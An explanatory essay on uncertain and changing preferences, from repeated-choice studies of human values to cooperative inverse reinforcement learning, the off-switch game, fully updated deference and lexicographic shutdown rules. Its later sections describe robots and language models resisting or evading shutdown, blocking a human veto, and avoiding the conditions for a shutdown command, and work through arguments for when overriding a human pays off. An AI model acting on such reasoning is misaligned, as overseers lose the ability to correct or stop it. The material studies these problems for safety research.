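Suppose the sister asks "country or city?" once a month for ten months. If θ is fixed and Mara knows it, her answers vary only because of noise. She picks one favourite most of the time, but less consistently if θ is close to zero. The order of her answers carries no information, so answers a month apart are as likely to disagree as answers nine months apart.

If θ is fixed but Mara is still learning it, her answers follow her current estimate. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) models such a learner this way. Each new visit tends to change her estimate less than the one before. With the N(0, 1) prior and the noisy visits from earlier, the change has a variance of 0.2 at the first visit and 0.02 at the eleventh. The variances of all these changes add up to at most 1, the variance of her prior, however many visits she makes.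 Her answers should therefore settle, unless θ is so close to zero that her estimate keeps crossing zero.

If θ itself drifts, nothing limits the total in this way. With a random step of variance 0.2 each month, the total is 2 after ten months and keeps growing. Mara's answers will agree less the more time passes between them, and there is no reason for them to settle.

Finally, if there is no θ, Mara makes up an answer from whatever comes to mind, or says something to be polite. Her answer can depend on which place her sister mentions first, and it may change within a minute if her sister rewords the question.

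One person can fit several of these models. Mara might be learning how much she values quiet while her desire for company drifts, and she might have no view about thatched roofs.

### The same patients, ten times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their answers to a serious question. They showed participants pairs of fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. In one pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and could work ten hours a week after the transplant. The second would gain 20 years, had one dependent, could work thirty hours a week, had waited two years longer and was overweight. About 63% of the answers favoured the first patient.

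Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features so that people would be less likely to notice the repeats. They designed three of the six pairs to be uncontroversial and three to divide opinion. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but the results come from the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions.

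The table shows how often participants departed from their own more common answer, averaged over people.

| Repeated pairs | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial | 0.5–1.0% | 0.4–1.0% |
| Intended to be controversial | 4.7%, 6.1%, 10.3% | 14.2%, 13.6%, 12.1% |

In Study One, only the pair with 10.3% really divided people. The paper's abstract reports about 10–18% for controversial pairs, but the results for individual pairs run from about 10% to 14%.

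These percentages are easy to misread. They measure how often a person departs from her own more common answer, so they cannot exceed 50%. Someone who flipped a coin at each of 20 showings would average about 41%. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time departs from it 14% of the time, but she contradicts herself on 24% of pairs of occasions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24).

People also varied widely around this average. On each controversial pair in Study Two, between 15 and 23 of the 52 participants never changed their answer, while three or four split their answers almost evenly. If everyone had been 86% reliable on a pair, a participant who saw it 20 times would have had about a 5% chance of never changing her answer. Many people had a firm view on a given pair and a few were nearly guessing, but only 5 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

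### Slips or close calls?

Carelessness does not explain these changes well. After each choice in Study Two, participants had to confirm it or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one controversial pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. The number of differences between the patients also explained little. One uncontroversial pair differed on all five features and still got the same answer 99% of the time.

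The closeness of the choice explains the changes better. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight she gave each feature, then used those weights to score every patient. Participants changed their answers more often when the two patients in a controversial pair had closer scores, and the correlation between the score gap and consistency was 0.43. The logistic model predicts this, since noise can reverse a small preference more easily than a large one. However, the weights were estimated partly from the repeated pairs themselves, which could have produced some of the correlation automatically.

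*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from other pairs. The 404 participants, who each completed three to five sessions, were again less consistent when the scores were close. They departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair.

Wavering on close calls doesn't rule out the other models, though. Someone who is learning θ, or who puts an answer together on the spot, will also waver most when the considerations nearly balance. And someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose either without having changed or learned anything.

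Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a statistical model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions. In Study Two, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. Even a simulated participant who followed one rule perfectly would have scored only 88.6%, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine anyone's rule exactly.

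The researchers take the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people changed how they decided from session to session, but the gap alone can't distinguish change from noise. The invented participant never made a mistake, so someone with fixed values and noisy answers would also score below 88.6%.

The time between sessions can help. Keswani and colleagues found that models fitted to sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was only −0.12. Noise alone predicts no decline. Their participants also seemed to differ in the kind of change they showed:

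- Some gave steady answers and came to rely more on the feature they cared about most. They may have been settling on a view, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut.
- Fifty-five people often changed their answers to the repeated pairs, but the overall pattern of their choices stayed much the same, as noise would predict.
- Another 153 changed both their answers and their apparent weights. For them, a model trained on one session usually predicted later answers worse as time passed, which fits drift better than noise.

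The researchers divided people at the median on each measure, so the sizes of these groups don't show how common each kind of change is. They conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, can't show why a particular person changed. She would have to give her reasons as well.

### Answers without a preference behind them

The kidney studies do not establish whether the participants had preferences before anyone asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews two older lines of research on this question.

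Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion found only a low correlation between the answers people gave at different times on several political issues. Many people answered almost at random when interviewers repeated a question months later. Researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person has no opinion but answers anyway, to be helpful or to avoid seeming ignorant. The pattern of answers shifts sharply when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option, and non-attitudes don't predict what people do or what they think about related issues.

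The second line of research is about constructed preferences, which people form when someone asks. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose A over B when comparing the two but give B the higher value when rating each on a numerical scale. Equal noise in both methods wouldn't explain this, because the answer depends systematically on the method. Similarly, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Slovic concluded in 1995 that people don't already have a complete ranking of their options when they are asked.

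The political scientist John Zaller described how people might construct an answer. They hold many considerations, some for each side, and answer from whichever come to mind. Suppose Mara has ten considerations, seven for the country and three for the city, and she thinks of three at random and goes with the majority. She will say "country" 82% of the time. If her sister has just mentioned how far the cottage is from a cinema, one of the three is certain to favour the city, and the figure falls to 58%.

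If Mara's sister always asked in the same way, she couldn't distinguish this from a fixed θ with some noise, but she could by changing what Mara has in mind. Even then, she would learn something from Mara's answers, because the seven-to-three balance is a stable fact about Mara. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone prefers A in 75% of contexts, a researcher can reasonably treat this as a weak preference. They object to treating non-attitudes the same way, because the researcher can't learn anything about what the person values from that variation.

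One proposal lists four signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person does and fits with their related attitudes. Lasting over time isn't enough, because someone can consistently answer a different question from the one asked. Suppose Mara's sister asks whether she loves quiet, meaning having no neighbours, and Mara thinks she means having no traffic. Mara could say yes every month for a year and still mislead her.

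The kidney choices were much steadier than the answers Converse described, so most of them probably weren't non-attitudes. They could still have been constructed preferences, because the participants saw the same features on the same kind of screen each time and could have built much the same answer every day.

Asking can also change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews evidence that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Repeated choices can also make people more committed. If Mara's answers settle after six months of questions, the record would look the same whether she had learned θ or formed a preference by answering.

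### Ten answers in a row

Sometimes the order of the answers is revealing. Suppose Mara says "city" (A) for five months and then "country" (B) for five, giving AAAAABBBBB. Her sister considers three explanations.

If Mara has no view and flips a coin each month, every sequence of ten answers has the same probability:

0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098

If Mara has a fixed preference, equally likely to be for either place, and reports it correctly 90% of the time, then five of her answers must be mistakes:

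0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ = 0.0000059

If she changed her mind once, the change could have come after any of the first nine answers. Suppose each of these times is equally likely, she is equally likely to have preferred either place at first, and she again reports her current preference correctly 90% of the time. If she changed from city to country after the fifth answer, all ten answers are correct, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A change after the fourth or sixth answer requires one mistake, and so on. Averaging over all possible times and both directions gives a probability of 0.024.

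The table compares this sequence with two others.

| Answers | Coin flips | Fixed preference | One change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAABBBBB | 0.00098 | 0.0000059 | 0.024 |
| AAAAABAAAA | 0.00098 | 0.019 | 0.00054 |
| ABABABABAB | 0.00098 | 0.0000059 | 0.000018 |

The sequence AAAAABBBBB is about 25 times more likely if Mara changed her mind once than if she answered by coin flip, and about 4,000 times more likely than if she had a fixed preference. If her sister thought the three explanations equally likely beforehand, she should now be 96% sure that Mara changed her mind. A single "country" among nine "city" answers looks like a mistake. Of the three explanations, coin flips fit strict alternation best, but perfect alternation doesn't look much like coin flipping either, so the sister should look for an explanation that isn't on her list.

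The factor of 4,000 depends heavily on the assumption that Mara is 90% reliable. If the sister instead doesn't know how reliable Mara is and treats every figure from 50% to 100% as equally likely, the probability of AAAAABBBBB is 0.00036 with a fixed preference and 0.013 with one change of mind. A change of mind still explains the answers better, but only by a factor of 36, because Mara might have a fixed preference and be very unreliable.

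The comparison also can't show whether Mara had always been suited to the country and discovered this in the sixth month, or had been a city person until then. The calculation is the same in both cases because it uses only what she preferred at the time of each answer.

### Keeping options open

Economists have looked for differences in behaviour between people who are learning their tastes and people whose tastes are changing. Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) was an early step. It considers people who choose a set of options now and pick one from it later. Someone with a preference for flexibility never minds having extra options, and sometimes strictly prefers a combined set to each of the sets that make it up.

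Suppose Mara can sign for the cottage now, sign for the flat now, or pay to keep both available until spring. If θ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and she will know which by spring, keeping both available has an expected value of 0.5 to her, while signing for either home now has an expected value of 0. She should be willing to pay up to 0.5 to wait. If she already knew θ, she would pay nothing.

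If Mara expects only careless mistakes, she should want fewer options. Suppose she knows that θ = 1 but expects to pick the cottage only 73% of the time when both homes are available. Keeping both options is then worth 0.73 to her, while committing to the cottage now is worth 1.

*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's model to people who sometimes want to commit themselves. It also let people choose among a richer collection of sets, which makes the list of future tastes that explains a person's choices essentially unique, as it wasn't in Kreps's model. The list contains the tastes she acts as if she might have, and she may be wrong about them. Ahn and Sarver (2013) therefore combined people's early choices between sets with their later choices from those sets, and worked out when the two match. Suppose Mara pays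 to keep the cottage and the flat available but refuses to pay anything to keep a houseboat available. If she often wants the houseboat in spring, she had overlooked one of her possible tastes.

Mara's wish for flexibility shows that she is unsure what she will want in spring, but not why. She would pay the same 0.5 whether she expected to discover θ by then or expected θ to become 1 or −1.

Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, found a difference in how choices follow one another. A learner's present estimate is the average of the estimates she might have later. If Mara's estimate is 0.4 now, another visit might raise it to 0.9 or lower it to −0.1, but it can't be certain to fall below zero, because then her present estimate would be below zero too. So if a learner strictly prefers an option today, there must be some chance that she will prefer it again tomorrow.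 Frick and colleagues call this pattern consumption inertia and show that it characterises people who are learning about a fixed taste through simple repeated choices.

A changing taste needn't follow this rule. Mara may love the village in June and know that she will be sick of it by February. If she can predict her own change of mind, she isn't just learning about a fixed θ, because a learner who could predict her future estimate would already have adopted it.

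Consumption inertia differs from what Frick and colleagues call consumption persistence, in which people who chose a brand last time are more likely to choose it now than people who chose its rival. Persistence characterises tastes that change over time but tend to last. A researcher who saw only one round of choices couldn't tell people with either pattern from people whose tastes varied in some other way.

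The same theory gives a test for constructed preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 shoppers choose brand x and 40 choose brand y. In an otherwise identical group, brand z is also on the shelf, and 60 choose x, 25 choose y and 15 choose z. Brand z took no customers from x, so the people who chose x should be of the same kind in both groups, and the two sets of x buyers should make the same choices as each other next time. If seeing z changes what they buy next time, noise, learning and drift can't explain the difference, as long as tastes change for reasons unrelated to what people saw.

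*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) adds uncertainty about the world. In one example, a student doesn't know which jobs she will be able to get or which she would like. At some point in her degree she stops learning about her tastes, but she is still unsure about the job market. Duraj shows that, with enough data, a researcher can tell when someone stops being uncertain about her tastes and can compare how quickly different people learn.

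Suppose someone offers the student a guaranteed choice between a job in finance and one in government. If she is still learning her tastes, she gains by delaying the choice. Once she knows them, she gains nothing by waiting, since she could name the better job now. She might still want to keep a range of courses open, because the courses lead to jobs she can't be sure of getting.

Mara's sister couldn't run these tests on Mara alone, because they require the frequencies of different choices after each possible history, which researchers would normally estimate from many people. Frick and colleagues and Duraj also assume that a person's choices don't affect her tastes, which excludes the possibility that Mara comes to like hens by keeping them.

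### Was there anything to learn?

Even if Mara passed every test for a learner, this would show only that she behaves as if θ had been fixed all along. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell propose a test of compact description, and they think that by this test θ can literally have been fixed all along.

Wentworth and Lorell's test resembles the comparison of Mara's ten answers, because a model that gives data a higher probability also allows a shorter description of it. The description's length in bits is −log₂ of the probability, so AAAAABBBBB takes 10 bits under the coin-flip model, 17.4 under a fixed preference and 5.4 under one change of mind. But they would apply their test to Mara's feelings, not her answers, which lets them separate learning from change.

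If Mara's evenings in the country felt good from the beginning, one set of values describes all ten months, and only her beliefs changed in the sixth. If they felt flat for five months and good afterwards, two sets of values describe the ten months better, so her values changed. Wentworth and Lorell give ageing and pregnancy as typical causes of real change. Their example of a changed belief is someone who thinks he values power even at some cost to others, but feels more squeamish than he expected when he gets the chance to step on someone, and decides on reflection that he would always have felt this way.

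"On reflection" is the weak point. He never had the chance before, so he has no earlier feelings to check. He can only judge what he would have felt, and his present feelings may affect that judgment. Mara is in a better position if she kept a diary of her evenings.

Some critics think that "my values changed" is usually the better description. Someone who believed as a teenager that some cause was the highest purpose of human life, and no longer does, may simply have grown up. We need not suppose that the adult's values were hidden in the teenager all along. Others point out that learning about something should bring a person's beliefs closer to the truth, whereas desires may keep shifting without ever settling. The compression criterion allows for both possibilities, but Wentworth and Lorell do not measure how often one set of values describes a person's feelings well.

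Another objection is that a person's picture of herself explains much of what is attributed to her values. A commenter distinguishes liking something from liking the idea of oneself pursuing it. If Mara likes an evening alone in front of the television but hates to think of herself as someone who spends her evenings that way, she calls it an urge. If she likes both the evening and the idea of herself spending it that way, she says it is what she wants. On this view, she could move to a village where everyone admires solitude and come to count her evenings alone among her values, even though they feel the same as before.

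The reply to this commenter is that Mara's picture of the world already includes herself, so she can put one value on the evening and another on being a person who spends it that way, and learn about both from how each feels. This fits the example but complicates θ, because Mara now has two values that can conflict, and her neighbours can change one without changing the other. If her sister asks about the evening one month and about the kind of life Mara wants the next, she may get opposite answers even though Mara hasn't learned anything or changed.

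Another critic proposes that people learn a sense of which things could count as values and which changes in values are legitimate. Most people accept the new desires that come with puberty as their own and reject those that come with heroin, though both change what feels rewarding. The critic doubts that reward matters much to the values of reflective adults. If the critic is right, the sister should ask what caused the change in the sixth month, because she can't tell from the pattern of Mara's feelings whether Mara would accept the change as her own.

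The hardest case in the discussion is a person who loses all her reward signals and receives a device for programming them back in. She could restore her old pleasure in solving problems and her old disgust at eating bugs, or she could choose new feelings. The commenter who raises the case asks how her feelings could be evidence of her values when she programmed them herself. The reply compares her to the owner of a messaging app who restores a wiped database from a temporary copy. The database is still the normal source of the messages, and the copy is useful only because it was made from the database.

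The analogy explains why she would probably restore her old feelings, but it also implies that her values can outlast the signals, at least for a while. As the commenter notes, people already do something similar when they try to make the things they value more rewarding. Suppose Mara believes she values singing but finds choir practice dull, so she starts going with a friend and comes to enjoy it. Her later enjoyment is poor evidence that she valued singing all along, because she brought it about by acting on that belief.

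## How should an agent act while it is unsure what it values?

Mara has to live somewhere while she works out what she wants. She can choose now, based on what she already believes about θ, or put off the choice and learn more. If this is her only choice and she has nothing more to learn, her uncertainty makes no difference to what she should do.

### Averaging the utility functions

Suppose option a leads to outcome s with probability p(s | a), whatever θ is. Mara can work out the option's expected utility for each value of θ and then average over her beliefs:

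Σ_θ p(θ) × Σ_s p(s | a) × u_θ(s)

She gets the same total if she averages the utility functions first:

Σ_s p(s | a) × ū(s), where ū(s) = Σ_θ p(θ) × u_θ(s)

The average, ū, is an ordinary utility function. Someone who was certain that ū described her values would make the same choice as Mara.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this result to a robot that makes office supplies for someone. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts out thinking every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It sees her make two staples, concludes that θ is below 1/3, and gets no further evidence. The average of the values still possible is 1/6, so the robot should act as if it knew that θ was 1/6. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. It makes 90 staples, which are worth 75 on average, compared with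 50 for the mixture.

*Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) argues that uncertainty about preferences should play the same role in a decision as uncertainty about facts. This can mean acting on a preference other than the most probable one. The paper mentions Katherine, who is deciding whether to have another child. She may think she probably wants one, but if that preference would be weak and the opposite preference strong, she could reasonably decide against having one.

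### What finding out is worth

Suppose Mara has narrowed her values down to two utility functions. One, u₁, puts quiet first and has probability 0.6. The other, u₂, puts company first and has probability 0.4. She can choose among three homes.

| Home | Utility under u₁ | Utility under u₂ | Expected utility | Expected utility if u₂ is multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: remote farmhouse | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
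| B: city flat | 0 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| C: house in a small town | 7 | 7 | 7 | 18.2 |

She should take the house in the small town, although it isn't the best home under either utility function. If she could first find out which function was right, she would pick the farmhouse or the flat accordingly and get 10 either way. The value of information is therefore 10 − 7 = 3, and she should be willing to give up as much as 3 to find out, perhaps by renting a room for a few months.

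Imperfect information is worth less than perfect information. If a friend can tell which function is right 80% of the time, Mara should follow the friend's advice, which gives her 8 on average, so the advice is worth 1. If the friend is right only 60% of the time, Mara should take the town house whatever the friend says, so the advice is worth nothing. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* cites a theorem, published by Good in 1967, that free information is worth having whenever it could change the decision.

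So uncertainty about values affects behaviour once the agent can learn. Someone certain of ū would also choose the town house, but she wouldn't pay to learn more about her values.

### The missing scale

The last column of the table multiplies u₂ by 5. The person whom u₂ describes still ranks the homes in the same order and accepts the same gambles, but the flat now beats the town house by 20 to 18.2. To compare the two hypotheses, Mara needs to know how much a unit of u₁ is worth in units of u₂, and the model doesn't specify this.

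Setting the noise in her choices to 1 under both functions would give the functions a common unit. But this would treat being decisive as caring more, as with Mara and her more decisive sister.

*Uncertain preferences in rational decision* suggests that the problem may disappear for a single person. If Mara wonders whether she prefers the country greatly or only slightly, she presumably already has one scale in mind. The paper also mentions Ross's (2006) idea that feelings such as disappointment can be more or less warranted, depending on how much value is at stake. The suggestion seems right for θ as Mara first defined it, where every hypothesis uses the same unit. It helps less when she is torn between two very different ideals, or when a programmer gives a machine two utility functions from separate sources.

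Another answer is to normalise the functions, for example by stretching each one so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. Multiplying u₂ by 5 then has no effect, and the town house wins again. But the result now depends on options that Mara would never choose. Suppose we add a damp caravan, worth −90 under u₁ and 0 under u₂. This widens the range of u₁ so much that the other options all score between 0.90 and 1 under it. The flat then wins with 0.94, against 0.86 for the town house. Normalising also erases any real difference in stakes, so a hypothesis on which Mara hardly cares where she lives counts as much as one on which she cares a great deal.

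Mara could instead treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. The Nash bargaining solution, weighted by their probabilities, picks the option with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^0.6 × (u₂ − d₂)^0.4

where d₁ and d₂ are what each function assigns to the outcome if the parties fail to agree. If both are 0, the town house scores 7 and the other homes score 0. Multiplying u₂ by 5 multiplies every score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. But someone has to choose the fallback. If it is the farmhouse, no other home is at least as good under u₁, and Mara stays on the farm.

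Bargaining can also let an improbable hypothesis rule out an option. Even if u₂ had a probability of only 1%, the farmhouse would still score 0 and Mara would choose the town house, though the farmhouse would have an expected utility of 9.9. If she could divide her time between the houses, she would spend about 97% of it at the farmhouse under the same rule, so this effect matters most when she can't compromise.

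Finally, Mara could refuse to trade one utility function off against the other. Her preferences would then be incomplete, because she would prefer one home to another only if it were at least as good under both functions and better under one. None of the three homes beats another in this sense, so all three are acceptable. A stricter rule accepts only homes that are best under at least one function, so it rejects the town house, which has the highest expected utility. Neither rule needs a common scale, but both leave Mara with more than one acceptable home and ignore the probabilities she estimated.

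### Asking someone who knows

If the uncertain agent is a machine acting for Mara, it can also consult her. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) models this as a game between a human and a robot. At the start, the human observes θ and the robot does not, though both know the prior. At each step, both see the state, choose actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions. The robot therefore does best by working out what the human values and acting on it. If it learns that she wants coffee, for example, it should fetch her some without coming to want coffee itself.

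The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. Suppose that in the office-supplies example θ is 0.49, so she values staples slightly more than paperclips. Making two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, and making one of each would be worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more staples, worth 45.9, whereas one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. A robot that assumed she was making what she liked best would misinterpret her choice.

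Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues built on this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which examines whether such a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose an assistant program could sign a lease for Mara. The lease is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Signing at once is worth

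0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If the program waits and Mara knows her own values, she allows only the good lease:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The gain of 4 is the value of the information in her decision. If she makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, waiting is worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−10) = 4

At an error rate of 40%, waiting is worth 2, the same as signing at once. Above that rate, by the program's estimate, ignoring her serves her better than waiting.

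In this example, the program should wait as long as Mara's error rate is lower than its own probability of being wrong. If it were 90% sure that the lease was good, signing would be worth 8, and it would wait only if she erred less than 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is very likely to be right about where to go, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to stop it, so the car shouldn't offer him an off switch.

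They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how fast the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's utility. A correction is a decision by the human that overrules the robot's best guess. The |μ| term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. If her decisions didn't depend on the action's utility, the slope would be 0, waiting would never help, and the robot would have no reason to preserve its off switch.

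An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes it less useful to people. In simulations, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

### When the person is unsure too

In CIRL the human knows θ from the start. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses this assumption to exponentially reduce the computation needed. Its method can drop the assumption that the human acts rationally, but it still requires her to be fully informed.

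Mara isn't sure whether the lease will suit her. Suppose her only evidence about it is the evidence the program already has, so she also thinks it 60% likely to suit her. She will approve it whether it suits her or not, so waiting for her approval is worth 2, the same as signing at once. Her veto is useful only to the extent that she knows something the program doesn't, such as how she felt when she saw the house.

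Mara's mistakes may also differ from those in *The Off-Switch Game*, which models a noisy human whose errors become rarer as the stakes rise. Being wrong about θ isn't like random noise, and it could mislead her even about the most important choices. A program that recognised this would have less reason to wait for her approval on those choices, which is where a confident machine is most dangerous if it has misunderstood her.

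*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL system will shut down appropriately under four conditions. One is that the human never asks for a shutdown when continuing would be better, and another is that the system knows what the human has observed. Neither holds for Mara, because she can make mistakes about her values and the program can't feel what she feels. The system might still behave well, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

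Garber and colleagues showed that the guarantees can fail if the robot and the human have different beliefs about the world, even when the robot has learned the human's tastes correctly.

### When the robot has learned all it expects to learn

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide. If Mara errs 10% of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 5 to her. If the program could learn the truth from her diary, blocking her veto and reading the diary before deciding would be worth 6.

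The article *updated deference*, from Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turns this into a general objection. A machine that is unsure of its utility function may let people switch it off because they know more about that function than it does. But it may do better by learning from them and then pursuing the function on its own. Once it has learned all it can from them, it has no reason to defer to them. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

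Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer rushes to switch it off, so it learns that blue is wrong. Suppose the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Guessing between the remaining two has an expected value of 0.5, and so does making half of each. If people would achieve 0.6 without the AI, it should let them switch it off. But if it can resist, find out which product they want and make that, it gets nearly 1.

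The averaging result implies that a machine that is still uncertain after it finishes learning will act as if ū were its fixed utility function. It will then resist correction if people would choose something that scores badly on ū. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist earlier, while it is still learning.

Making the machine's uncertainty permanent does little to make it defer to people. If it can't learn anything from their behaviour about which function is right, it has no reason to think they would pursue the right one, and so no reason to defer. If what they do is fairly good under every function it still considers possible, a more capable machine could probably find something better under all of them.

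None of this would matter if the machine learned the right utility function, because it would then do what people want. The danger is that it learns to care about people's favourite colour but assumes they want paperclips. It could then ask about the colour, get an honest answer and still cover the world in paperclips.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With probability 0.1, a programming error makes the robot use 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot then values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the human tells it about θ. If θ is 1, the action is actually worth −50. The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5, so the game as a whole has a negative expected value even if the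 human gives perfect instructions.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it for the same reason. If the programmers force the robot to obey the command, the human can achieve an expected value of 0.9. But a robot that knows about the command may find a way to avoid situations in which the human can give it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes a correctly programmed robot shut down too. Giving it just enough to make up for the reward it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the command slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the command slightly raises it.

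Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both papers by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, replied to the MIRI argument in the discussion that Astral Codex Ten reports. He thinks MIRI undervalues the progress in having a machine learn values instead of having programmers write them down. Someone who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write a procedure that finds it. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but he denies that this makes the machine easier to switch off if the rule is wrong.

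Russell also argues that the machine would let people switch it off, because it would start with a weak prior and converge only gradually. This is a good reply if the prior includes the truth and the observation model is right, since the machine would then defer while it was ignorant and become trustworthy as it learned. It doesn't cover Carey's case, where the correct utility function isn't among the robot's hypotheses. And neither more evidence nor a "none of these" hypothesis would rule out the reversed account of a person's values.

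The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether designers can get the prior and observation model right. Carey thinks it is unrealistic to expect both to be free of important errors, and prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends only on a small module engineers can check.

### Letting people decline to choose

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, accepts the basic off-switch argument but argues that the usual way of asking people about their preferences undermines it. A robot learns from a person's stated preferences, then decides whether to defer to her. If she sometimes errs and the robot isn't uncertain about her utility function, deferring is never the best choice. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, a robot that used only its single best estimate of her utility function never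 deferred.

People can look error-prone even when they aren't. Suppose Mara has two utility functions, one for quiet and one for company. The village scores 4 higher than the flat on quiet, and the flat scores 3 higher than the village on company. When she has to choose, she weights quiet by w and company by 1 − w, so she picks the village whenever w is above 3/7. If w varies between occasions around an average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, she chooses the village 76% of the time.

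She has made no mistake about either value, but a robot that assumes she has a single utility function will conclude that she answers wrongly 24% of the time, and it may overrule her. Companies usually collect preference data for language models by making people choose between two answers, so Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon call this procedure flawed from the start.

They propose letting her say that neither option is better. The robot then learns both utility functions and compares options only by dominance, much as Mara did when she refused to trade quiet off against company. If she is rational, no other action is strictly better for the robot than deferring to her.

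This result is weaker than it may sound, because acting at once might also be undominated, and then it wouldn't follow from the theorem that the robot should defer. If Mara is both torn and prone to error, whether the robot should defer depends on the details. If she answers "neither", asking again later might help, but not if she holds two values that she will never reconcile.

### Putting shutdown above everything else

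The same paper proposes a separate rule for shutdown, so that obedience doesn't depend on the robot's uncertainty. The paper cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over other instructions.

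A designer could give the robot a bonus for following a shutdown instruction. Suppose the bonus is 100 and the robot could gain 10 on each task by evading shutdown. With eleven tasks left, evasion is worth 110, more than the bonus. Any finite bonus fails if there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus would make every option that earns it equally good, so the robot would have no reason to choose a useful action over a useless one.

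Lexicographic utilities avoid this by comparing options on the most important criterion first, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter. The robot first checks whether each option follows the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no number of completed tasks can make up for disobedience. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because they lack the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers, which guarantees that enough small gains eventually exceed any large one.

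Strict priority works badly when consequences are uncertain. A robot with "do not kill" at the top of its list could never drive a car, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and his co-authors think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear, provided that something else can take over safely, as a pilot does when the autopilot is switched off.

They also require that the robot never cause its own shutdown unless someone has asked for it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops a similar requirement, because a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to turn it off.

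In the lexicographic model, the person has already decided whether to order a shutdown before the robot acts. The robot can't disobey the order, but the model doesn't cover what the robot might do beforehand to stop her from giving one. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out time, and that an agent planning ahead might accept a loss now to control its shutdown button later.

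## How can an observer learn the values of someone who is still learning them?

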